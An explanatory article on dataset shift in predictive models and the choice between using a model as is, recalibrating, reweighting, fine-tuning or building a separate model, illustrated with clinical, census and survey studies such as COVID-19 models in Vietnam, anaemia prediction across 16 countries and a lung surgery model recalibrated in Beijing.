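# Reweighting, fine-tuning or separate models when a population differs from the training data

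## What can change when a model meets a new population

A predictive model learns a pattern from past cases, and that pattern may no longer hold when new cases come from other people, places or equipment. Statisticians call this problem dataset shift. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) trained models on Oxford hospital records to identify COVID-19 patients from vital signs and blood tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.76 to 0.82 at four English hospital groups, including Oxford's. The model that did best in Vietnam scored 0.58 at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 at one in Hanoi.

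The source population is the people or cases that supplied the training data, and the target population is those on which the model will be used. Let x stand for a case's inputs (age, blood pressure, a sound recording) and y for the outcome to be predicted (a disease, a missed loan payment, the words spoken). In the source population, P(x) is how common each kind of input is, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is how often each outcome occurs among cases with a given input, which is what a risk model tries to estimate. Q(x), Q(y) and Q(y|x) are the same quantities in the target population.

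### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease over the next ten years from age and diabetes. Its developers train it in general practice, and a diabetes clinic then uses it. The clinic has far more diabetics, but a 60-year-old diabetic may well have the same risk in either place.

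In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome still look the same: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Flu causes the same cough in January and July, but a January cough is much more likely to be flu. P(y|x) therefore also changes, by a predictable amount. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu in the source data, and the model correctly gives one patient a 25% chance. If half of all patients have flu in the target population, the odds of flu before considering symptoms are nine times higher, 1:1 instead of 1:9. By Bayes's rule, the formula for combining evidence with a base rate, this patient's odds also rise ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1, which is a 75% chance.

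In conditional shift, the same input leads to the outcome at a different rate in the new population, P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), and no change in the base rate accounts for the difference. For example, borrowers with identical salaries and debts may default at different rates if some live where the state pays generous unemployment benefit. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can handle arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

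The relation between inputs and outcome often appears to change, a problem called conditional shift, because nobody recorded a relevant variable. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) constructed an example from US census data. They trained a model on West Virginians to predict who had a job, and deliberately left education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent difference in how people's traits related to employment was largely due to the missing education data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables make conditional shift common in tabular data. In image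 recognition, covariate shift is more common, because people label the same picture in much the same way everywhere.

Changes in measurement can do similar damage. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer model that used family history as an input. Research studies recorded even a harmless cancer found late in a distant relative's life, whereas ordinary clinics tended to note family history only when it was remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history is therefore a worse sign in clinic records than in study data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives a simulated example in which a model estimates tumour size from a CT scan, but the image also depends on the dose of contrast agent, the dye that makes tissue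 show up. If the training data include few patients with low doses, the model learns a relation between image and tumour size that is wrong for them.

Real populations seldom differ in only one of these ways. In the two Vietnamese hospitals, 75% and 65% of patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in the English ones, which looks like label shift. Many of the Vietnamese patients without COVID-19 had other serious infections, so the negative cases looked different too. The Vietnamese hospitals did not routinely run some of the blood tests found in the English records, and a few haemoglobin values were so low that staff may have entered them in the wrong unit.

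### Discrimination, calibration and word error rate

A risk model's discrimination and calibration can fail separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The opening example uses this measure. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients given a 10% risk go on to have the event.

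A model might predict heart attack risks of 40%, 20%, 10% and 4% for four patients, of whom those at 40% and 10% go on to have heart attacks. Each patient who had a heart attack can be paired with each who did not, which makes four pairs. The model gives the patient who had one the higher risk in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every prediction by 20 changes the risks to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, but the AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order is the same. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that, with an error of that size, a patient whose true risk is 40% would be told it is 2% and might go without preventive treatment.

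Smaller errors of this kind can also change who is treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With treatment offered at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

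Whether a model's calibration or its AUROC changes in a new population depends on the type of shift. Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift, provided the source data cover every kind of target case, though its AUROC may change. Under label shift, the AUROC stays the same but the model loses its calibration. This is because covariate shift preserves how often the outcome follows a given input, which determines calibration, while label shift preserves how inputs are distributed among positive and among negative cases, which determines the AUROC. He expects covariate shift mostly in prognosis, where a model predicts later effects from their causes, and label shift mostly in diagnosis, where it predicts a disease from its symptoms.

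He then looked at 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC between the original study and a later test was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but the support is thin because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models and the data contained no usable calibration figures.

A fall in AUROC is therefore not proof of a bad model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that discrimination tends to be lower where patients resemble one another, simply because there is less to tell them apart. Nor does a steady AUROC mean that all is well. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy had an AUROC of 0.708 where its developers built it and 0.718 in an outside group with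 fewer cases. In the outside group its risks were much too high: a predicted 50% would have corresponded to something like 26%. (That group had only 100 patients, so the AUROC is itself uncertain.)

Speech recognition needs another yardstick, since its output is a string of words. The standard one is the word error rate (WER), which *Too Good to Be True* (2026) sets out as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

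where S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words actually spoken. Someone says "take two tablets after breakfast every day", and the transcript reads "take ten tablets breakfast every single day". That is one substitution, one deletion and one insertion in seven words, a WER of 43%. A transcript with enough invented words can exceed 100%. The measure also gives every error the same weight, as *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) complains, so "ten" for "two" costs no more than a stray "single".

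The kind of error can also change in ways the total error rate doesn't show. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) splits the word error rate of current dictation systems into its parts. For Google's Gemini on quiet English, extra words were 3.7% of the script and wrong words were 2.1%. On other languages, extra words fell to 0.9% and wrong words rose to 7.8%.

### The options, and what each can repair

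A practitioner with a model from elsewhere has five broad choices, here in rough order of how much target data they need.

| Option | What it involves | Target data needed | Shift it can in principle repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as is | No change to the model | Cases with known outcomes, for testing only | None, though a good model may withstand covariate shift |
| Recalibration | Adjusting the output and leaving the ranking largely or wholly intact | The outcome's frequency, or a modest set of cases with outcomes | Label shift, and risks that are too high or too low across the board |
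| Reweighting | Training again on the source data, with more weight on cases common in the target population | Inputs, without outcomes | Covariate shift |
| Fine-tuning | Continuing to train the existing model on target data | Inputs with outcomes | All three, given enough data |
| Separate model | Keeping a model for one population only | Inputs with outcomes, usually the most if training starts from scratch | All three, given enough data |

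Developers can build a separate model from scratch or by specialising a shared one, so this approach overlaps with fine-tuning. A pooled model, by contrast, is trained on several populations together.

A model needs no correction if only the mix of inputs has changed and the model is flexible enough to have captured the true relation across the whole range. Dockès and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged as the baseline for judging every other remedy. Recalibration suits label shift because the ranking is still sound and Bayes's rule supplies the correction. It cannot fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order, as happened in Vietnam.

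Reweighting needs the original training data but no outcomes from the target population, so it doesn't fit a simple ordering of methods by how much data they need. Each source case gets the weight Q(x)/P(x). If people over 70 are 10% of the source population and 30% of the target, each of them counts three times. Reweighting can't make up for people who are absent from the source data, however, and very large weights let a few cases dominate the result, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. In Cai and colleagues' employment data, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80% when people up to 25 were over-represented in training. When the training data contained nobody older than 25, the remedy was to collect data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

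Handling conditional shift generally requires outcomes from the target population. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of models that output a set of plausible answers, a method without target outcomes may be justified if someone has verified that the shift is a covariate or label shift. If anything may have changed, new inputs reveal only how the inputs differ, so somebody has to label a sample of target cases. The Maryland example is a partial exception because the missing variable was known and available. The condition "given enough data" in the table matters because a flexible model trained on few cases learns their noise. Van Calster and colleagues think it reasonable to build no model at all when the dataset is small.

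### Intended behaviour

Developers usually want more than accuracy from a model. Intended behaviour means these other aims, such as treating groups alike, relying on legitimate evidence or refusing harmful requests. An adapted model can lose some of this behaviour while its accuracy stays the same or even improves.

Overall accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same after adaptation even when a minority's error rate rises. Suppose a target population of 1,000 people has a majority of 900 and a minority of 100, and a model is right for 90% of each group. After adaptation, it is right for 840 of the majority instead of 810, and for 60 of the minority instead of 90. The total is still 900 correct answers, but the minority's error rate has risen from 10% to 40%.

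A training procedure can also return many different models with equally strong results on held-out source data, a problem that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls underspecification. The paper reports that such models could behave very differently once in use, in fields from medical imaging to language processing. The models may rely on different evidence, and evidence that was useful in the training data can become irrelevant or misleading elsewhere, according to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022). For example, a lung model might rely on signs of disease or on the make of scanner that happened to be used for the sickest patients, and an accuracy score from that same hospital would not show which.

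The options in the table also change a model to different degrees. Recalibrating with one formula for everybody keeps cases in the same order, but it can still move more people from one group than from another across a treatment threshold. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the training rewards only what the target data measure. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on ordinary questions in a new language and then test it on more of them. Neither step includes harmful requests, so a good score is no evidence that the chatbot still refuses them.

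## Testing the unchanged model and finding out what differs

The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged. Only a test on local cases can show whether it still works, and medical models often do worse outside the place where they were developed. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of AI models that hospitals were using or regulators had approved. In the country or city where developers built them, the models were right in 82.9% of cases, compared with 77.3% for clinicians judging the same cases. Elsewhere, the models were right in 74.1% and the clinicians in 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

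The home and away figures average over different sets of models and diseases, so the gap of nearly nine points between them does not measure how much a single model loses by moving. Chen and colleagues conclude that models away from home still perform about as well as clinicians, but their data are too limited to establish that. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Even this gap was not statistically significant, because fewer than 5% of the patient groups came from such countries (none came from low-income ones). The search ended in January 2024, so the review covers few tools built on language models.

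Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied the Epic Sepsis Model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model performed badly when researchers tested it at a large academic centre, where *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that its AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

### Preparing a fair test

A tester first has to check that the local variables and outcome mean the same as they did in the source data. This takes work even when every country uses the same questionnaire. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, predicted anaemia in young children from standardised household surveys in 16 countries. They defined anaemia as haemoglobin below 11 grams per decilitre after adjusting for altitude, because people who live higher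 up naturally have more haemoglobin. Of 152,230 records, they excluded 80,493 with no usable haemoglobin result and another 2,881 outside the age range of 6 to 59 months, which left 68,856 children.

More than half of these children lacked at least one of the model's inputs, and in Armenia, Bolivia and Jordan every child did. The researchers filled each gap with the median or the most common value in the training data, which lets the model run but adds no information about the child. The children with blood tests may also differ from those without, for instance in how easily their families can reach a clinic.

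The next step is to collect a sample of local cases with known outcomes, ideally everyone on whom staff would have used the model during some period. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, suggest starting with a hospital's historical records and then running the model in "silent mode". The software stores its predictions for current patients without showing them to clinicians, and the hospital later compares them with what happened. Historical records give a quicker answer, but silent mode uses the live data feed, where a blood test result that appears in the historical records may not yet have arrived when the model runs.

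### How many local cases the test needs

The calibration check usually determines how many patients are needed. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk. Meeting it takes about 2,000 patients if 10% have the event, and about 20,000 if 1% do.

A smaller sample can still reveal whether risks are badly wrong on average. If 20 of 200 patients have the event, the observed rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%, so the test could not distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that predicts 13% on average. With 200 events among 2,000 patients, the interval is 8.7% to 11.3%, and the test could tell them apart. A full calibration curve needs more data because it compares predicted and observed rates at every level of risk, and splitting the 2,000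 patients into ten groups leaves only 200 in each.

In the anaemia data, Armenia had 1,313 children, the fewest of any country, and the calibration curves of all four models were irregular there. The best model's AUROC in Armenia was 0.764, with a wide interval of 0.678 to 0.830. In Guatemala, which had 9,987 children, the same type of model scored 0.724, with a narrower interval of 0.698 to 0.746.

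Measuring performance by subgroup cuts the sample further. Brima and colleagues analysed subgroups that had at least 50 children and included both outcomes. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.65 from 25 children with anaemia and 25 without has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.80, from guessing to a rather good model. Brima and colleagues found that models did about equally well across sex, household wealth and mother's education, but this is more persuasive for the large subgroups, some of which had over 1,000 children, than for the small ones.

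If the model still ranks cases as well as before and only its predicted risks are wrong, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking is also worse, or the model makes many more mistakes, the tester needs to know why.

### Dividing the loss between kinds of shift

Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides a fall in performance between a change in the mix of inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The two can be separated only for kinds of cases that both populations contain. If the source data include nobody over 60, there is no source outcome rate for 70-year-olds to compare with the local one.

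The method therefore compares the populations on an artificial shared mix of cases. Let p(x) and q(x) be how common a kind of case x is in the source and target populations. Its share of the artificial mix is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

so cases common in both populations count heavily and cases rare in either count little. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on source cases kept out of training, and on target cases with known outcomes.
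2. Train a second model to guess, from the inputs alone, which population a case came from.
3. Weight each source case by the estimated probability that it came from the target population, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source, after correcting for unequal sample sizes.
4. Calculate both error rates again with these weights.

Suppose the source population is 80% young and 20% old, and the target population is 20% young and 80% old. In the source population, the model errs on 10% of the young and 20% of the old. In the target population, it errs on 20% of the young and 30% of the old. The shared mix is half young and half old.

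| Outcomes from | Mix of cases | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 12% | |
| Source | Shared | 15% | 3 points |
| Target | Shared | 25% | 10 points |
| Target | Target | 28% | 3 points |

The ten-point drop is measured with the mix of cases held fixed and only the source of the outcomes changed, so it reflects a changed relation between inputs and outcome. The remedy is to collect local outcomes or add a missing variable. The three points before it arise because the target population has more of the cases that the model already found hard in the source population, and reweighting may help with these. The last three points come from cases that are common in the target population but rare in the source, and the natural remedy is to collect more of them.

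Cai and colleagues checked the method on shifts they had made themselves, so they knew the right answer, and the method gave it in both of the following cases. In the Maryland example, it attributed 6.3 points of the loss (standard error about one point) to a changed relation and 2.1 points to the mix of inputs. When the training data contained nobody over 25, it attributed 17.2 of about 17.4 points to cases rare or absent in training.

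The method is less reliable as a guide to choosing between reweighting and new data. When young people were merely over-represented in training, it still attributed most of the loss (5.2 of 7.5 points) to the last step, which suggests collecting more cases. Yet reweighting the existing data fixed the problem. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two input steps somewhat arbitrary.

They also used the method to find out why a remedy had failed. The task was to classify land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. An ordinary neural network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, almost all of it because the mix of image features had changed. A technique called DANN trains the network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. This cut the loss from the mix of features to 1.7 points, but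 the network now lost another 5.3 points because the relation between features and land use differed, so the total was about the same. Forcing the representations to be alike had evidently removed information that the network needed.

The method needs target cases with known outcomes, handles only two populations at a time, and fails if the two have no kinds of cases in common. It works on errors averaged over individual cases, so it can't divide up a fall in AUROC, which depends on pairs of cases.

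Cai and colleagues' method can also make label shift look like a more serious problem. Label shift changes the relation between inputs and outcome, so part of the loss appears in the middle step. A tester can check for this by running the method again with the outcome in place of the inputs. If a changed base rate explains the loss, the middle step should shrink to almost nothing. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, which tests statistically for changes in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and reports the results on comparable scales. It works with tables, text and images. DetectShift measures how much the data have changed, whereas Cai and colleagues' method measures how much each change worsens the model's performance.

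### How often the relation itself changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, used this kind of decomposition in a benchmark called WhyShift, which covers income, house moves and public health insurance in the US census, as well as road accidents and taxi journeys. The paper reports 169 pairs of source and target populations where performance fell sharply. The main cause was a changed relation between inputs and outcome in 80% of these pairs by one count and 87.2% by another.

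That share applies to failures, not to all moves to a new population, because the researchers selected pairs with large losses. It also includes changes caused by label shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a comparison of 15 prediction tasks in fields including finance, health and education, found that models lost most where the frequency of the outcome had changed most. Recalibration may therefore be able to repair some of the losses in WhyShift. Later work has compared a wider range of shifts but has not settled this question. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* covers 7,650 shifts between places in three US census datasets, and still describes research on changed relations as limited.

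Liu and colleagues also tried to identify which people a model gets wrong and how to improve it. They trained models on Californians to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, and tested them in Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and income differed most between the two places for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

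The researchers then guessed that language was the missing variable, since these jobs depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. The census recorded proficiency in English, but the standard version of the dataset left it out. When they added it, all 22 learning methods did better in Puerto Rico. The same variable made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so adding a variable that helps with one target population may not help with another.

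Many of the 22 methods were designed to withstand shifts or to treat groups more equally, but these did no better overall than ordinary ones. Performance did improve when the researchers used target data to choose among a method's settings. A small local sample can therefore help to select a model even when it is too small to train one.

### The same prediction in 16 countries

Brima and colleagues compared four models: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees; and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables. TabPFN needs no further training for a new task because it predicts each new case from labelled examples supplied with it.

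The inputs included the child's age, growth and recent illnesses, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude. The researchers first trained and tested each model within one country. They then tested on one country at a time after training on the other 15. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models for six of the countries.

| Country tested | Trained in the same country | Trained on the other 15 |
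|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.72–0.76 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Guatemala | 0.71–0.73 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.64–0.67 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Liberia | 0.53–0.61 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Ghana | 0.66–0.68 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Bolivia | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.66 |

In 13 of the 16 countries, the best and worst models trained elsewhere were less than 0.04 apart. Differences between countries were larger, and Brima and colleagues conclude that the target country mattered more than the choice of model. This is probably because all four models had the same inputs, which left out some of the main causes of anaemia. The models had no direct information on malaria, inherited blood disorders or diet, which vary greatly between countries, and a better learning method could not have supplied it. Survey teams may also have differed in how carefully they measured haemoglobin, and the surveys ranged from 2008 to 2024.

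Ghana and Bolivia were exceptions. In Ghana, logistic regression scored 0.668 and LightGBM 0.569, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. In Bolivia, LightGBM scored 0.658 and logistic regression 0.495, which is no better than guessing. TabPFN, the most sophisticated model, averaged 0.69 across the 16 countries when it had local examples, compared with 0.66 for logistic regression, but both averaged 0.63 when they had data only from other countries.

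Liberia and Armenia show why a local test needs a benchmark, such as the score of a locally trained model. Imported models scored under 0.60 in Liberia, but models trained on Liberian children did hardly better, because anaemia there was hard to predict from these inputs. In Armenia, imported models scored higher than in Liberia but about 0.1 lower than locally trained ones. Armenia therefore had far more to gain from adapting the model, although the imported models' scores alone would have made Liberia look like the bigger problem.

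The researchers also trained each model on a single country and tested it on each of the other 15, for a total of 240 country pairs. Most AUROCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72. Models often worked well from one country to another but poorly in the opposite direction. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia worked comparatively well elsewhere. Those trained in Armenia or Jordan generally did poorly in other countries, and a few logistic regressions had AUROCs as low as 0.40, which means they tended to rank healthy children as more at risk than anaemic ones.

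Brima and colleagues attribute this to the variety of causes in the training country. Where poor diet, infection and poverty all contribute to anaemia, a model can learn something about each. A model trained where one cause dominates is of little use in a country with several. A country whose data is good for training can still be hard to predict, as in Ghana, where three of the four models did poorly when trained only on other countries.

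Finally, the researchers trained models on small numbers of local records alone. Below about 200 records, TabPFN ranked children better than the other three models. With very few records, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia. The tree-based models caught up as the number of records grew. These results are useful for a health service with little data, but they don't show whether a model trained on 200 local records is better than one trained on tens of thousands of foreign records, or whether combining the two would be better still. The calibration results are limited in a similar way, because they cover only models trained and tested in the same country.

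### One external test or repeated local ones

Developers commonly validate a medical model externally, by testing it on patients from somewhere other than where they built it. Youssef and colleagues would instead test the model at each hospital before the hospital starts using it, and again at intervals afterwards. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models rely on how a hospital works as well as on biology. A model that predicts readmissions might use discharge practices or the timing of tests, and Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious if one worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Even identical predictions can have different effects, because staff at one hospital may act on an alert that staff at another ignore.

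Regulatory approval of an AI medical device doesn't mean that its clinical effectiveness has been evaluated. Researchers led by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had undergone such an evaluation, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

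The case for local testing is strong, but external tests are still useful. A hospital choosing among several models can't easily run all of them in silent mode, and results from many other sites would help it draw up a shortlist. The series of external tests in the anaemia study also showed how much performance varies from place to place and which countries supply useful training data, which a single local test can't show. Youssef and colleagues argue for local testing in a short commentary, without a trial comparing the two policies.

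Most of the effort in testing a model goes into collecting outcomes. A hospital that sees 50 cases of a disease a year needs four years to reach the 200 events suggested for a calibration curve. By then its patients, equipment or treatments may have changed. Smaller and more frequent tests can catch a large error sooner, but they will miss moderate ones and sometimes raise false alarms. For a model that predicts heart disease over ten years, a test on new patients takes a decade, so the hospital has to rely on old records.

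Repeated tests become harder to interpret once clinicians start to use the model. If it correctly identifies a patient at high risk and treatment then prevents the event, the records contain a high prediction and no event, as they would if the model had been wrong. A hospital that treated these cases as errors might lower the predicted risks of patients who benefit from treatment. Predictions from the silent period avoid this problem because no clinician has seen them, which is a good reason to make that first test large enough.

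## Correcting the output with recalibration and new thresholds

When a model still ranks local cases well but gives risks that are too high or too low, the cheapest repair is to adjust its output. Many clinical risk models are logistic regressions. Such a model starts from a constant, called the intercept, and adds each input multiplied by a coefficient. The total is the logit of the predicted risk p, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

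logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A risk of 50% has a logit of 0, and a risk of 10% has a logit of about −2.2.

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, describes updates that range from a new intercept to new inputs. More extensive updates require more local cases with known outcomes because there are more numbers to estimate. The table shows how many numbers each update must estimate for a model with eight inputs, based on the formulas in *Improving prediction models with new markers*.

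| Update | What changes | Numbers to estimate | Can the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Every logit moves by the same amount | 1 | No |
| New intercept and slope | Every logit is also stretched or compressed | 2 | No, if the slope is positive |
| Re-estimated coefficients | Each input gets a new weight | 9 | Yes |
| One added predictor | A new input joins the model | 3 if the old inputs keep their relative weights, 10 if not | Yes |

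The first two updates use the formula

logit(p′) = a + b logit(p)

where p′ is the corrected risk. For a new intercept alone, b is fixed at 1 and only a is estimated. To estimate both, a statistician fits a logistic regression to the local outcomes with the original logit as its only input. If b comes out below 1, the original risks were too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

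As long as b is positive, a case with a higher original risk also gets a higher corrected risk, so the AUROC doesn't change. A negative b would reverse the order and turn an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. A negative estimate of b therefore suggests that the model ranks local cases backwards and needs more than recalibration. The formula uses only the predicted probability, so it also works on the output of a neural network, although the systematic review found no guidance on updating such models.

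*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* says that when a model ranks new patients well, simple recalibration can often improve calibration about as much as re-estimating the coefficients. If the ranking is poor, the model needs new coefficients or inputs.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Under label shift, the correction needs no individual outcomes from the target population, only the overall rate. If the outcome's frequency is s in the source population and t in the target population, the corrected risk is

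p′ = (t/s)p / [(t/s)p + ((1 − t)/(1 − s))(1 − p)]

This is the same as changing only the intercept, with b = 1 and a = logit(t) − logit(s). In the earlier flu example, where the odds rose ninefold, a is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Lenders use this formula because they often have a forecast of next year's default rate but can't yet know who will default. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares it with multiplying every risk by the same factor. Suppose the default rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Multiplication would turn a borrower's 60% risk into an impossible 120%, whereas the label-shift formula gives about 75%.

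Tasche also shows that many different corrections can match a target default rate while giving individual borrowers different risks. Each correction implies a different assumption about what has changed. A lender can partly check the label-shift assumption by averaging the corrected risks of its current borrowers. If the original model was well calibrated and the average is far from t, something other than the default rate has changed.

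### A European lung surgery model in Beijing

In *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried the first three updates on Eurolung1, a European model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. They applied its 2016 version to 1,085 patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, of whom 91 (8.4%) had complications. Surgeons used keyhole surgery on 98% of these patients, compared with 26% of those in the European data. The Chinese patients were also younger and more often women.

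The original predicted risks were too high on average. Re-estimating the intercept lowered it from −2.465 to −3.119, a change of −0.654, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.52. A 10% risk (odds of 0.111) becomes about 5.5% (odds of 0.058), and a 30% risk becomes about 18%. The AUROC was 0.694 before and 0.695 after. The new intercept doesn't change how patients are ordered by risk, so this difference must come from the calculation.

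When the researchers also re-estimated the slope, all the coefficients grew by about a third. In the formula, a is about −0.11 and b is about 1.34. This spreads the risks out, so an original risk of 10% becomes 4.5% and an original risk of 30% becomes 22%. The AUROC was again 0.695.

Re-estimating every coefficient raised the AUROC only to 0.703, and some of the new coefficients look like noise. The original model treated open-chest surgery as riskier than keyhole surgery, with a coefficient of 0.497. The new coefficient was −0.917, which makes open surgery look protective, but only 25 patients had open surgery. The coefficient for chronic kidney disease rose tenfold based on five patients. Huang and colleagues report no separate test group for the updated models, so even the small gain in AUROC is probably exaggerated.

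The right intercept also depends on how a hospital defines the outcome. The main analysis used a European list of complications, which left out fluid build-up around the lungs, a common complication in Beijing. Counting it added 94 cases and roughly doubled the complication rate. A simpler 2019 version of Eurolung1 had been well calibrated in Beijing without correction, but it failed the calibration test under the broader definition.

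### One model with a baseline for each country

A model used in many countries may need a different correction in each, and an average can hide this. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model, tested in 12 studies, for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins. The average ratio of predicted to actual cases was 1.02, close to the ideal of 1, but in a new population it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72.

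Riley and colleagues also report a test of a breast cancer model in eight countries. The test measured the calibration slope, the b of the recalibration formula, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. The slope for a new country would probably fall between 0.41 and 1.58 (the 95% prediction interval), so the predicted risks could be much too extreme in some countries and much too close together in others.

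The researchers then re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country and kept all the predictor effects the same. The prediction interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08. Most of the variation in calibration had therefore come from differences in baseline mortality, and one set of coefficients could work in all eight countries. A new country would still need data on its own death rate to make this correction.

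New baselines work less well when the predictors have different effects in the new population. Riley and colleagues give the example of the Cambridge diabetes risk score, which researchers developed in mostly white areas of Britain. It ranks people less well than QDiabetes, a score based on a more ethnically diverse population. They argue that in such cases important predictors are missing, and a new model may be necessary.

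### Child mortality models in Kenya

A correction can also become outdated. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, studied four models from Malawi and Uganda that underestimated the risk of death among children in Kenyan hospitals. Their largest test was of RISC-Malawi, a model for children with pneumonia. They re-estimated its intercept and slope on 30,343 children admitted to 20 hospitals from 2014 to 2018, then tested the recalibrated model on 20,326 children admitted to the same hospitals from 2019 to 2021.

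Before the update, the calibration intercept was 0.81 (0 is ideal), so the odds of death were a little over twice what the model predicted. A predicted risk of 5% meant a real risk of nearly 11%. After the update, the later patients had an intercept of 0.13 and a slope of 1.08 (1 is ideal), and a predicted risk of 5% meant a real risk of just under 6%. The three Ugandan models also improved, but none of the four models reached an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

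The remaining error in RISC-Malawi probably arose because the patients had changed again. In Malawi, 3.2% of the children had died, compared with 8.1% of the Kenyan children used for the update and 9.6% of those in the later test. The share with severely low blood oxygen rose from 13.4% to 24.0% between the two Kenyan groups. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75, which recalibration could not have prevented. Ogero and colleagues suggest that the relation between the predictors and death also differed between the populations. Data quality is another concern, since 68% of the records used for the update were incomplete and the researchers had to estimate the missing values.

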